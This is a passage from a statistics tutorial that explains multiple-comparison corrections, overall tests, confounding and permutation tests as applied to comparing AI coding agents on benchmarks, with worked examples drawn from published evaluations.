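The rising thresholds still keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. Before the procedure rejects its first true one, it can have rejected at most the m − m₀ false ones, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/m₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true hypotheses to have a p-value of 0.05/m₀ or lower. Each has at most a 0.05/m₀ chance of this, and those chances add up to at most 5%.

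Holm improves most on Bonferroni when most of the effects are real, because its threshold rises with each result that passes. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests whether seven decision rules keep their error rates below 2.5%. The largest p-value is 0.040, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0071. Holm compares it with 0.05 because the other six results have already passed, so it passes too. When only a few of many effects are real, Holm's threshold barely rises. In *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which planted biases in test data to see which methods would find them, Holm flagged almost the same results as Bonferroni.

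### Benjamini-Hochberg and Benjamini-Yekutieli

With many comparisons, an analyst may accept a few false positives as long as they are a small share of the findings. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, with the share counted as zero when no result is significant. If 2 of 40 significant differences are false positives, that is a familywise error, but the share is only 5%. When every null hypothesis is true, any significant result is a false positive, so the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate.

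The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (1995) limits the false discovery rate.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with 0.05 × i/m.
3. Find the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold. That result and all those with smaller p-values are significant, even if some of them exceed their own thresholds.

The thresholds in the example are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Since 0.036 is below 0.04, four differences are significant, including A's lead over B.

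The guarantee holds for tests that are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence, in which small p-values tend to occur together. Two-sided tests of all the pairs on a leaderboard do not generally meet that condition. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version (2001) allows any dependence by dividing every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For five tests this sum is 2.28, so the first two thresholds are 0.0044 and 0.0088, and only the smallest p-value is significant. Under the worst possible dependence, the ordinary procedure could exceed its stated rate by the same factor, reaching 11% for five tests and 32% for 325.

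The table gives adjusted p-values, which a reader can compare directly with 0.05.

| Method | Limits | Dependence allowed | Adjusted p-values | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Familywise error rate | Any | 0.005, 0.060, 0.100, 0.180, 1 | 1 |
| Holm | Familywise error rate | Any | 0.005, 0.048, 0.060, 0.072, 0.30 | 2 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | False discovery rate | None, or positive | 0.005, 0.030, 0.033, 0.045, 0.30 | 4 |
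| Benjamini-Yekutieli | False discovery rate | Any | 0.011, 0.069, 0.076, 0.103, 0.69 | 1 |

Under Benjamini-Hochberg, A's lead over B is significant only because three of A's other leads have smaller p-values. If those three p-values had all been above 0.20, the p-value for A's lead over B, 0.036, would have been the smallest of the five, and its threshold would have been 0.01. Adding obviously weak agents to a leaderboard can therefore help small gaps at the top reach significance under Benjamini-Hochberg, whereas under Bonferroni it makes significance harder to reach.

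Benjamini-Hochberg's false positives are also likely to be among the narrowest gaps, which are often the ones readers care about. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted biases than Bonferroni or Holm did, but a much smaller share of what it flagged was real. Holm is safer when someone will act on a single comparison, such as which of two leading agents to buy, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a broad survey of which agents differ.

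### Does Bonferroni require independent tests?

*When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* reports 23 exact McNemar tests of ways to pass lessons from one attempt to the next. Four have p-values below 0.05. The paper does not correct the p-values for multiple comparisons, and one reason it gives is that Bonferroni "assumes independent tests", while its comparisons are correlated.

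The Bonferroni correction is valid whether or not the tests are independent, because the sum of the separate chances of a false positive is always an upper limit on the familywise error rate. Dependence only affects how far below 5% that rate falls. With ten tests of true null hypotheses, it is 4.9% if they are independent and 0.5% if all ten are the same test repeated. The common belief that Bonferroni requires independence may come from confusion with the Šidák correction, whose usual derivation does assume it. Šidák uses the threshold 1 − 0.95^(1/m), which for ten tests is 0.0051 instead of 0.0050. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) correctly treats Holm's method as valid under any dependence, and for that reason applies it to four benchmarks that all score the same trained models.

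The memory paper considers Benjamini-Hochberg more suitable, but none of the four results passes it. The smallest p-value, from a 17–3 split, is 0.0026, against a threshold of 0.0022. The paper describes this result as at the boundary and the other three as just above it, but the next p-value is 0.031, about seven times its threshold of 0.0043.

A better argument for the strongest result, the 17–3 split, uses a method that the statistician Robert Tarone proposed in 1990. In 16 of the 23 tests, the two methods differed on eight questions or fewer, so the exact p-value could not have been below 0.0078. At a threshold of 0.05/7, or 0.0071, those 16 tests can never produce a false positive, and the chances for the other seven add up to at most 5%. The 17–3 split is significant at this threshold. The analyst chooses the threshold by looking only at how many questions the methods differed on, not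 at which method won them.

The Bonferroni correction can still be too conservative when tests are strongly correlated. Arawjo gives the example of 8 models with 5 prompts each, which makes 40 combinations and 780 pairwise comparisons. He recommends two alternatives based on simulations.

- **Shaffer's procedure** uses the logic of pairwise comparisons. If any two of five agents differ, at most six of the ten null hypotheses can be true, because at most four agents can still be equal. After one rejection, the threshold therefore rises to 0.05/6, compared with 0.05/9 under Holm.
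- **The Romano-Wolf procedure** estimates the correlation by resampling. It resamples whole tasks for all agents together, records the largest of the pairwise test statistics each time (after centring them so that chance is the only source of differences), and takes the value that this maximum exceeds 5% of the time as the threshold. Arawjo recommends it only with 30 or more tasks.

For five agents with similar correlations, resampling lowers the required z modestly, from 2.81 with Bonferroni to about 2.73.

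### Which comparisons belong to one family?

All these corrections depend on m, the number of comparisons, and the analyst decides which comparisons to count. Ten agents make 45 pairs, but there are only nine comparisons if each agent is compared with the next one in the ranking, or if one agent is the baseline for the other nine. At an overall significance level of 0.05, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0011 for 45 tests and 0.0056 for nine.

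A larger family of comparisons makes real differences harder to detect. With five agents, and therefore ten pairs, A would need to lead by 21 of the 45 discordant tasks (33–12) instead of 15 (30–15). To keep 80% power, the benchmark would need about 70% more tasks than for a single comparison. Kotawala calculates that a family of 40 pairs would need 2.11 times as many tasks as a single comparison.

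The family of comparisons should match the claims the results are meant to support. When a paper introduces one new agent, the claim is usually only that this agent beats certain baselines, so those comparisons are the family. Readers of a leaderboard can compare any two entries, so the family includes all pairs, and their number grows with every new entry. Kotawala accepts either neighbours or all pairs, as long as the analyst declares the choice before seeing the p-values.

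*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, is stricter. It ranks nine models and reports only the eight adjacent pairs, but corrects for all 36 pairs because it tested them all. Three of the adjacent pairs are then not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. They share this value because Holm's method doesn't let a result's adjusted p-value fall below that of a stronger result.

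When many pairs of agents are compared, even large gaps can fail to reach significance. In *GameEngineBench*, La, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agents 110 game-programming tasks and ran exact McNemar tests on all 55 pairs with Holm's correction. They found significant differences in 27 pairs, but none among the top four agents, which passed 46.4%, 34.5%, 33.6% and 31.8% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 led the second-place agent by 13 tasks. If exactly one of the two had passed on 25 tasks, for example, the split would be 19–6, with a p-value of 0.015. That would be significant as a single planned comparison but is well above the threshold of 0.0018 at which Holm's procedure stopped. La and colleagues say the order of the top four "should be read as a tie", but "undecided" would be more accurate, since a 12-point lead is weak evidence that two agents are equal.

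Ding and Do state that no difference between the seven models on their 16-task neutron-instrument benchmark is significant. This is correct only with a correction for the 21 pairs of models. In single-answer attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 passed seven tasks and Qwen3-32B passed none, which gives an exact McNemar p-value of 0.016. That comparison could not have met the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0024, which requires at least ten discordant tasks (tasks that only one of the two models passed), because it had only seven.

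Researchers often split their tests into several families. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) applies Holm separately to 24 main comparisons and to 4 tests that remove or change a component, which limits the familywise error rate to 5% in each group and 10% across both. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) names a primary and a secondary family and controls the paper-wide error rate only for the primary one, so the secondary results are best treated as leads to follow up.

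At its limit, this approach leaves a single primary comparison, which needs no correction. If the analyst chooses A against B beforehand as the study's main question, that test has a 5% chance of a false positive however many other tests are run. Correcting it for side questions would only make a real difference harder to find. The analyst can also run several tests in an order fixed beforehand, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first non-significant result. This keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, because one can occur only if the first true null hypothesis in the order is rejected.

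The memory paper also defends its uncorrected p-values on the grounds that its framework specified several of the main tests in advance. That argument does not extend to a long list of tests, because 23 planned tests produce as many false positives as 23 unplanned ones. Which tests count as one family is also partly a convention. Two tests in separate papers would go uncorrected, but the same two tests in one paper might each need to meet a threshold of 0.025.

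### Overall tests

Instead of testing pairs, an analyst can ask whether there is any difference at all among k agents. For pass/fail results on shared tasks, the standard method is Cochran's Q. Let Tⱼ be the number of tasks agent j passes, T̄ the average of these totals, and Rᵢ the number of agents that pass task i. Then

Q = k(k − 1) Σ(Tⱼ − T̄)² / Σ Rᵢ(k − Rᵢ),

which the analyst compares with the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. A task that every agent passes or every agent fails adds nothing to the denominator. The denominator is in fact the total number of discordant tasks over all pairs, so with two agents Q is McNemar's χ².

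A, B and the cheaper agent C passed 96, 81 and 93 of the 300 tasks. A and B differ on 45 tasks and A and C on 43. If B and C differ on 44, then

Q = 6 × (6² + 9² + 3²)/132 = 5.73,

and p = 0.057. The overall test finds no significant difference among the three. Holm agrees, since it raises the p-value for A and B from 0.036 to 0.108.

A significant Q suggests that some agents differ but does not show which ones. *Terminal Agents* (2026) compares three coding systems on two benchmarks with two models, and Q is significant for all four combinations of benchmark and model (p between 0.0003 and 0.0051). Exact McNemar tests, with Holm's correction for 12 comparisons, then show that SWE-agent differs from mini-SWE-agent on one benchmark and from OpenHands on the other. *MemCo* (2026) likewise uses a rank-based Friedman test to compare six methods overall, followed by separate comparisons against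 each baseline.

A significant overall test also does not justify uncorrected pairwise tests when there are four or more agents. One very weak agent is enough to make Q significant, and if the remaining agents are equal, the tests among them can then produce false positives as often as if no overall test had been run. With exactly three agents, the two-step method is safe because if any agent differs from the others, at most one pair can be equal.

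Mixed models handle several agents and related tasks in a single analysis. They represent each result as the sum of an agent effect, an effect for the task's group, an effect for the task, and random noise. Mandujano Reyes fitted a mixed model to the results of six language models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. His first version included the subject but not the individual question, and so lost the benefit of pairing. The standard error of a difference was 1.57 percentage points. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from Miller's paired formula.

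In the same data, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 after Bonferroni or Holm correction. Only two of those three were also significant in the mixed model, where the third had a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes recommends running an overall test before making any pairwise claim. Holm's procedure does not need that step because it limits the familywise error rate by itself. Requiring both tests to be significant can only reduce power.

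### Terminal-Bench 2.0 and APEX-Accounting

A reanalysis of the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 results tested all 325 pairs among 26 agents. The benchmark has 89 tasks, and each agent attempted every task at least five times. The analyst resampled whole tasks with all their attempts and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction at a 5% false discovery rate. About 77% of the pairs differed significantly, but only one of the 25 pairs of agents adjacent in the ranking did. The agents ranked 5th to 13th all scored between 62% and 67%.

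Pooling the attempts as if they were independent would have made the confidence intervals half as wide. This is consistent with the intraclass correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 between attempts at the same task, which implies that pooling five attempts per task narrows the intervals by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0.

The reanalysis found no significant difference in the other 23% of pairs, about 75, and calls them "statistically equivalent" even though it set no equivalence margin. Some of these pairs may differ by several points.

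Repairs to the benchmark also show that a ranking can be stable overall but unreliable for agents ranked next to each other. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks and released the repaired tasks as version 2.1. They describe the ranking of 19 agents as stable, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions, but that correlation still corresponds to a typical move of about 1.6 places.

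*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer ranking. It tested nine models on 160 accounting tasks, and 34 of the 36 pairwise gaps remained significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The other two gaps, of 1.2 and 1.9 points, were between models ranked next to each other.

Part of the contrast comes from comparing different sets of pairs. Among all pairs, 94% differ significantly on APEX-Accounting and 77% on Terminal-Bench. The gap is much wider among neighbours in the ranking, where 6 of 8 pairs differ significantly on APEX-Accounting and 1 of 25 on Terminal-Bench. The nine accounting models are spread over 32 points, so neighbours are four points apart on average, whereas nine of the Terminal-Bench agents fall within a five-point range.

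The main APEX-Accounting score is the share of grading criteria a model meets, averaged over three attempts, rather than a pass rate. Each task has about 14 criteria. This method gives credit for partial work and spreads out the models' scores.

| APEX-Accounting measure | Best model | 95% interval | Worst model | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 56.4% | 52.7% to 60.2% | 24.4% | 32.0 points |
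| Tasks passed completely | 9.5% | 6.0% to 13.4% | 0.2% | 9.3 points |

The best model's interval is about 7.5 points wide on both measures, but the range of scores is more than three times as large for the criteria as for complete passes. The top three models score 9.5%, 8.4% and 7.7% on complete passes, and a test would be unlikely to find a significant difference between them. The clear ranking on the criteria therefore shows which models do more of the work correctly, but not which ones finish more tasks without an error.

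The correction was also mild. When 34 of 36 results are significant, the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for the weakest of them is 0.047, close to the uncorrected 0.05. Three of the gaps between neighbouring agents that remained significant, each just under four points, have adjusted p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 and would not be significant under Bonferroni. One of them is Claude Fable 5's lead over Muse Spark 1.1 at the top of the table.

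Clustering also makes the significance of those three gaps less certain. The 160 tasks come from ten fictional companies with 16 tasks each, but the paired t-tests treat the tasks as independent. If the differences between two models had an intraclass correlation of only 0.03 within a company, the standard errors would be 20% larger, which could make some of the three gaps non-significant. The wider gaps, between models two or more places apart, would probably remain significant because their adjusted p-values are all below 0.01.

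## Why do tests of many task features produce false correlations?

Researchers often try to explain why an agent passes some tasks and fails others by correlating success with features of the tasks, such as the length of the issue, the size of the reference patch (the repair the project's developers made) and the number of files it changes. They may also include features of each attempt, such as the number of steps. They then report the features with p-values below 0.05. Each feature adds another test, so false positives accumulate as they do across pairs of agents. A false correlation also tends to recur from one agent to the next, and a correlation can be misleading even when it isn't due to chance.

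*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined three repair tools, all built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with the issues divided into four equal groups by length. The tools did best on the shortest issues, worse as the length approached 500 tokens, and better again on the longest. The paper explains that short issues tend to be simple, while very long ones contain error logs and instructions that guide the tool. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test whether the pattern is statistically significant. With 125 tasks per group and pass rates near 50%, a feature with no effect would produce an average gap of about 9 points between the best and worst groups by chance. The opposite pattern would have been just as easy to explain, since short issues can leave out details and long ones can distract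 the tool.

### Point-biserial and Spearman correlation

The point-biserial correlation measures how strongly a numerical feature is related to a pass/fail result:

r = ((M_pass − M_fail)/s) × √(p(1 − p)).

Here M_pass and M_fail are the feature's averages over the passed and failed tasks, s is its standard deviation over all tasks, and p is the pass rate. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient with a pass coded as 1 and a fail as 0. Suppose the issues in the 96 tasks that agent A passed average 220 words, those in the 204 tasks it failed average 260, and the standard deviation is 160. Then r = −0.25 × √(0.32 × 0.68) = −0.117. To test it, the analyst calculates

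t = r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²))

and compares it with a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For A, t is −2.03 and p is 0.044, so A seems to do worse on longer issues.

Spearman's correlation replaces the values with their ranks, which suits features such as patch size, where a few enormous patches could dominate the result. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, provide data for an example. They recorded how often six language models wrote new test files while repairing software in the same simple scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest pass rate but came fourth in test writing. GPT-5.2 came third in pass rate and last in test writing, with new test files in only 2.4% of tasks. Over all six models,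 Σd² is 56 and ρ is −0.60. That looks like a strong negative relationship, but the p-value is 0.24, because six models can easily line up this well by chance.

### How many false correlations to expect

With 500 tasks, any correlation beyond about ±0.09 is significant at the 5% level. A correlation of 0.09 explains less than 1% of the variance in the results. If an agent passes half the tasks and half the tasks have the feature, this correlation corresponds to a pass rate of about 54% with the feature and 46% without it.

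If a researcher tests 20 independent features that have nothing to do with success at the 5% level, one will be significant on average, and there is a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Repeating the analysis for five agents makes 100 tests and produces an average of five false positives. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests raises the correlation needed for significance from 0.09 to about 0.135.

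Researchers often run more tests than the number of features their paper names. Patch size, for example, can mean lines added, lines deleted, separate edits or files, on a linear or logarithmic scale, with or without test files. A researcher who tries several of these versions and reports the one that gives a significant correlation has run several tests.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) report in *Beyond Resolution Rates* that they tested 90 task features. Using the results of 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, they compared 12 tasks that no agent solved with 25 that every agent solved. Each of the 37 tasks has a small reference patch in a single file. Five features differed between the groups with p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce 4.5 on average.

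Some of the five correlations may still be real. Four involve features that measure how extensive the task's tests are, and the strongest, for the number of failing tests that the repair must make pass, has a p-value below 0.001. Ninety independent significance tests of irrelevant features would produce a p-value that small only about 9% of the time. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, though, at most the two smallest p-values could remain significant. Mehtiyev and Assunção base their conclusion on reading the agents' attempts, not on these features. They found that in 10 of the 12 unsolved tasks the best agents had misjudged where or how broadly to make the repair, for example by treating a symptom and leaving the cause.

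### Why a chance correlation seems to replicate

If all the agents attempted the same tasks, checking whether a correlation found for one agent holds for the others is a much weaker test than it seems.

Two of the tools in the 2025 study by Liu and colleagues show why. OpenHands solved 265 of the 500 tasks, Tools Claude solved 245, and 205 of those were the same tasks. The correlation between their pass marks is therefore

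(205/500 − 0.53 × 0.49) / √(0.53 × 0.47 × 0.49 × 0.51) = 0.60.

An irrelevant feature may happen to be more common among the tasks OpenHands solved. Tools Claude also solved most of those tasks, so the feature will probably be more common among its solved tasks too. If the feature's correlation is significant for OpenHands, it has the same sign for Tools Claude about 96% of the time, and is significant in the same direction about 25% of the time. For unrelated agents, these figures are 50% and 2.5%.

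The same happens with A and B, whose pass marks correlate at 0.65. If A's correlation of −0.117 with issue length is due only to chance, the expected correlation for B is 0.65 × −0.117, or −0.076.

With five agents and 20 irrelevant features, the average number of false positives is still five, but they cluster on the same features. If every pair of agents has a correlation of 0.60, on average about one of the 20 features will be significant in the same direction for two or more agents, compared with about 0.24 for unrelated agents. A paper could then describe the feature as "consistent across agents", although the agreement comes from how the feature happens to be distributed across the tasks. Testing more agents on the same tasks can't correct this, but testing on new tasks can.

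### Tasks, attempts and agents

The size of a chance correlation depends on the number of independent units, which in feature studies can be tasks, attempts or agents. Issue length is a feature of a task, the number of steps is a feature of a single attempt, and a habit such as usually reading the code before editing it is a feature of an agent. When the feature is a habit, each agent contributes one data point, however many tasks it attempted.

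The table shows how large a correlation must be to be significant at the 5% level, using the numbers in Mehtiyev and Assunção's dataset. The last column applies a Bonferroni correction for ten tests.

| Unit | Number | One test | Ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 9,374 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| Tasks | 500 | 0.088 | 0.125 |
| Agents | 19 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Distinct language models or combinations | 14 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

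Testing a task feature on all the attempts lowers the threshold for a significant correlation from 0.088 to 0.020. But this repeats the mistake of pooling runs, because the 19 attempts at a task share one issue and one reference patch, so they aren't independent. If different agents' results on the same task have an average correlation of 0.3, this test will find about 44% of irrelevant features significant.

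Data from *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* show how much the choice matters. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) turned recorded conversations between developers and coding agents into 242 tasks and ran 12 combinations of model and scaffold three times on each. The success rate was 36.6% on 62 tasks where the developer never objected to the agent's work in the original conversation, and 25.8% on 164 tasks where the developer objected at least once. Treating the 8,136 attempts as independent would give this gap a z of 9.3. But there are only 226 tasks, and if every attempt at a task had the same result, z would be 1.5. The correct value lies between the two, and the paper rightly presents these rates as descriptive.

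For their main analysis of task size, Lu and colleagues treated each task as one data point, the share of its 36 attempts that succeeded.

### Nineteen agents

The main behavioural findings in *Beyond Resolution Rates* treat each agent as one data point. Agents that wait longer before their first edit have higher pass rates (ρ = 0.68), as do agents that spend more of their steps on validation, such as running tests (ρ = 0.50). Agents that spend more of their first ten steps editing have lower pass rates (ρ = −0.78). With 19 agents, the p-values are about 0.001, 0.03 and 0.0001, respectively.

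Mehtiyev and Assunção report no correction for these correlations and do not state how many agent-level measures they tried. They sorted agents' actions into 13 types, so many measures were available. If they tried only the three in the paper, all three correlations pass Holm's procedure. One more measure with a non-significant result would make the validation finding fail. The correlation of 0.68 would still pass with up to about 36 measures, and the correlation of −0.78 with several hundred. The two stronger findings are also nearly the same finding, because an agent that delays its first edit has fewer early steps left for editing.

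The 19 agents are also not independent. They use only 14 distinct language models or combinations of models, and pairs of agents with the same model had the same result on 71% to 93% of the tasks. If 14 is the better sample size, the correlation of 0.50 is not significant even as a single test, 0.68 is significant alone but not after correction for ten tests, and −0.78 is significant either way. Even 14 overstates the number of independent agents, since several of the models are successive versions of Claude and 12 of the 19 agents run in one of two scaffolds.

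Early editing is therefore probably correlated with low pass rates in this group of agents, but making an agent wait before editing might not improve it. The four weakest agents all use older models in the SWE-agent scaffold, and newer models may read more before editing and, for unrelated reasons, repair more bugs.

An experiment can separate these explanations, and Chen and colleagues ran one on a related habit, writing new test files. They changed the instructions for four models to encourage or discourage this habit, then compared each model with its own earlier run on the same 500 tasks. When asked to write tests, GPT-5.2 began doing so on 93% of the tasks. It solved 27 tasks it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved, so its total stayed at 359. When told not to write tests, Kimi K2 Thinking stopped doing so on 68% of the tasks and solved 13 fewer, with a 95% interval of −6.4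 to +1.2 percentage points for the change in pass rate. None of the four models' pass rates changed significantly.

The experiment gives little support to the idea that more testing by itself explains why some agents pass more tasks. However, it covers only new test files, which are just one part of validation, and the interval for Kimi includes a loss that many users would care about. Some of the earlier runs also used a different version of the scaffold.

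### Confounding, which no correction removes

Two variables can be correlated because a third one affects both, which is called confounding. Such a correlation is real in the sense that it would appear again on new tasks. Correcting for multiple tests reduces false positives caused by chance, but it doesn't address confounding. Adding more tasks doesn't help either, because chance correlations shrink towards zero while confounded ones keep their size and their p-values fall.

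The agent described in *Kozuchi Agent* (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) solved 374 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its success rate fell from 82% when its own patch changed one to four lines to 42% when the patch changed more than 100. The correlation between patch size and success was −0.197 (p = 0.00001), which the paper calls the strongest single feature signal. This correlation would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for about 4,500 tests, so chance is not a credible explanation.

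Bahrami and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of success depend on several variables. The variables were patch size, effort (the number of model calls and the running time) and difficulty (two measures of how often other agents solved the task). Once the model accounted for difficulty, the effects of patch size and effort were no longer significant, probably because hard tasks lead to larger patches and more failures.

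The formula for a partial correlation shows how adjustment can remove an association entirely. For a feature x, success y and difficulty z,

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

If difficulty had a correlation of 0.35 with patch size and −0.56 with success, the product of the two, −0.196, would account for nearly all of the observed correlation of −0.197.

The adjusted result shows only that patch size adds no clear information once we know how other agents did. The size of the required repair may still be related to difficulty. If tasks that require large repairs are harder for every agent, the other agents' results already reflect that, and adjusting for them removes a real effect of size along with the confounding. A coefficient can also lose significance just because its standard error grows when related variables enter the model. And because the patch is the agent's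 own, a large one may mean the agent was already struggling.

Confounding can even reverse the direction of a correlation. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, failed attempts were longer than successful ones for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112%, with every p-value below 0.001. This agreement among agents does not rule out confounding, because they all take more steps on harder tasks, which they also fail more often. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared attempts at the same task, the successful ones were longer on 63% of 416 tasks, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹).

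The comparison within tasks is also confounded. It holds difficulty constant but compares different agents, and the stronger agents may take more steps. We can't tell from either result whether an agent would do better with a larger or smaller step limit. To find out, we would need to vary the limit for the same agent on the same tasks.

### Comparing like with like

Researchers can reduce confounding by comparing similar tasks. Lu and colleagues compared ranks within each repository. They ranked every task on a feature and on its share of successful attempts, then subtracted the repository's average from both ranks. Each task is compared only with others from the same repository, so a repository that is hard for all agents and has long task descriptions can't create a correlation between the two. Repositories with a single task contribute nothing.

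Success still tended to be lower on tasks with longer descriptions (ρ = −0.43) and larger reference patches (−0.42 for lines and −0.35 for files). Lu and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling whole repositories, and all three are well below zero. The correlation with a fourth feature, the number of conversations behind a task, was −0.12, and the upper end of its interval was −0.01. Only about 14% of the tasks have more than one conversation, so that result could easily disappear in another sample.

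These correlations are too large and precise to be chance findings from four tests. Confounding within repositories remains possible, since a task with more requirements has both a longer description and a larger patch. The result on length also differs from the 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, where the longest issues were easier than those of medium length. This may be because a language model wrote Lu and colleagues' descriptions as lists of requirements, so a longer one contains more requirements, whereas a long GitHub issue often contains an error log.

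Conversations in which developers objected had a median of four relevant user messages, compared with one in conversations without an objection. After Lu and colleagues balanced the two groups on the number of messages, the gap between them shrank from 10.8 points to 2.3, with an interval from 13.6 points lower to 13.5 points higher. Most of the original gap may therefore reflect longer conversations about more complicated work, although the interval is too wide to be sure.

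### Differences between subgroups

Researchers also look for groups of tasks that one agent is especially good at. In the 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, OpenHands solved 25.3% of the tasks whose reference patch changes several files, and Tools Claude solved 11.3%. The two were almost level on single-file tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that OpenHands handles complex tasks best.

The percentages imply 71 multi-file tasks, of which OpenHands solved 18 and Tools Claude 8. Suppose only OpenHands solved 14 of these tasks and only Tools Claude solved 4. The exact McNemar test then gives p = 0.031. On the 429 single-file tasks, the corresponding split would be 46 to 36, with p = 0.32. These results don't show that OpenHands is better on multi-file tasks only, even though one is significant and the other isn't.

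That conclusion requires a test of the difference between the two leads, which statisticians call an interaction. OpenHands leads by 14.1 points on multi-file tasks and 2.3 points on single-file tasks. The standard error of the 11.8-point difference combines the uncertainty of both leads:

SE = √(5.8² + 2.1²) = 6.2 points.

This gives z = 1.9 and p = 0.056. Depending on how many multi-file tasks both tools solved, the p-value could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.11. The evidence for a special strength is therefore suggestive, and it is weaker still because Liu and colleagues also divided the tasks by issue length and estimated difficulty.

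By contrast, the general finding that multi-file tasks are harder is very unlikely to be due to chance. OpenHands' pass rate was 57.6% on single-file tasks, 32 points higher than on multi-file tasks (correlation −0.23, p < 0.000001). Confounding could again explain the difference, so this result doesn't show that the extra files themselves cause the failures.

### Listing and correcting every test

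The simplest remedy is to publish a list of every feature tested, including versions the researchers dropped. A reader who knows that a p-value of 0.02 is the smallest of 40 can discount it. Without the list, no one can apply the corrections afterwards.

*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) tested seven task features, taken from the reference patch, and four features of agent behaviour for each of six agents. It applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction separately to the 42 tests of task features and the 24 tests of behaviour. All 42 associations with task features remained significant, as did 22 of the 24 with behaviour.

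With 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks, even a weak association can be statistically significant. Shayanfar and colleagues measure the strength of association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. For a feature divided into six groups, a V of about 0.07 is significant in a single test. The task features had V values from 0.14 to 0.35, well above that threshold. The number of files an agent opened, relative to the number in its final patch, was significant for the largest Qwen model with a V of only 0.07. They use this case to warn against choosing a diagnostic by significance alone.

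They also warn that the correction does not account for shared tasks, related repositories or the mix of benchmarks. The six agents attempted the same tasks, so the 42 results amount to far fewer than 42 independent findings. More than half the tasks come from one benchmark, FEA-Bench. If agents did unusually badly there for a reason unrelated to the features, every feature that distinguishes FEA-Bench from the other four benchmarks would correlate with failure for all six agents. Testing the features within each benchmark would remove that possibility.

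### Shuffling the results

A permutation test can handle both correlated features and overlapping agents. The analyst leaves each task's features in place and shuffles the results across tasks, moving all agents' results on a task together. As in the Romano-Wolf procedure, the significance threshold is the value that the largest absolute correlation across all feature-agent pairs exceeds in 5% of the shuffles.

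Shuffling breaks any link between features and success but keeps the links among features and among agents. If 20 features were four groups of near-duplicates, the threshold with 500 tasks and one agent would fall from 0.135 to about 0.11. The analyst can shuffle only within repositories to stop differences between them from creating correlations.

Chen and colleagues used this joint shuffling when they pooled their six models, but with Holm's correction in place of the largest value. The models spread their test writing over 43% of the steps on tasks they failed to solve, compared with 38% on tasks they solved, a significant difference. They also ran each test file more often on unsolved tasks (1.69 times against 1.44), but that difference wasn't significant after correction. Task difficulty could explain both differences, and Chen and colleagues do not interpret them as effects of testing.

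### One model and new tasks

Researchers can put all the features into one model instead of testing them one at a time, and measure how well it predicts success. They must measure this on tasks that were not used to fit the model, because a linear model with 54 irrelevant features, fitted to 500 tasks, will appear to explain about 11% of the variance (54/499) in those tasks and none in new ones.

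Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) took this approach in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, using 45,769 tasks and one agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands. They list all 63 features they calculated, including nine they dropped because they overlapped too much with the rest. They fitted models to 80% of the tasks and predicted the other 20%. Given a random solved task and a random unsolved one, their best model gives the solved task a higher probability of success 86.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

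| Features in the model | Correct order |
|---|---|
| Reference patch (13) | 84.6% |
| Repository (14) | 83.9% |
| Wording of the issue (27) | 59.9% |
| Patch and repository (27) | 86.1% |
| All (54) | 86.3% |

With this many tasks, any correlation beyond 0.01 is significant, so a list of significant features would have been useless. Comparing statistical models is much more informative. The wording of the issue is somewhat related to success on its own, but it adds almost nothing to a model that already includes the patch and the repository.

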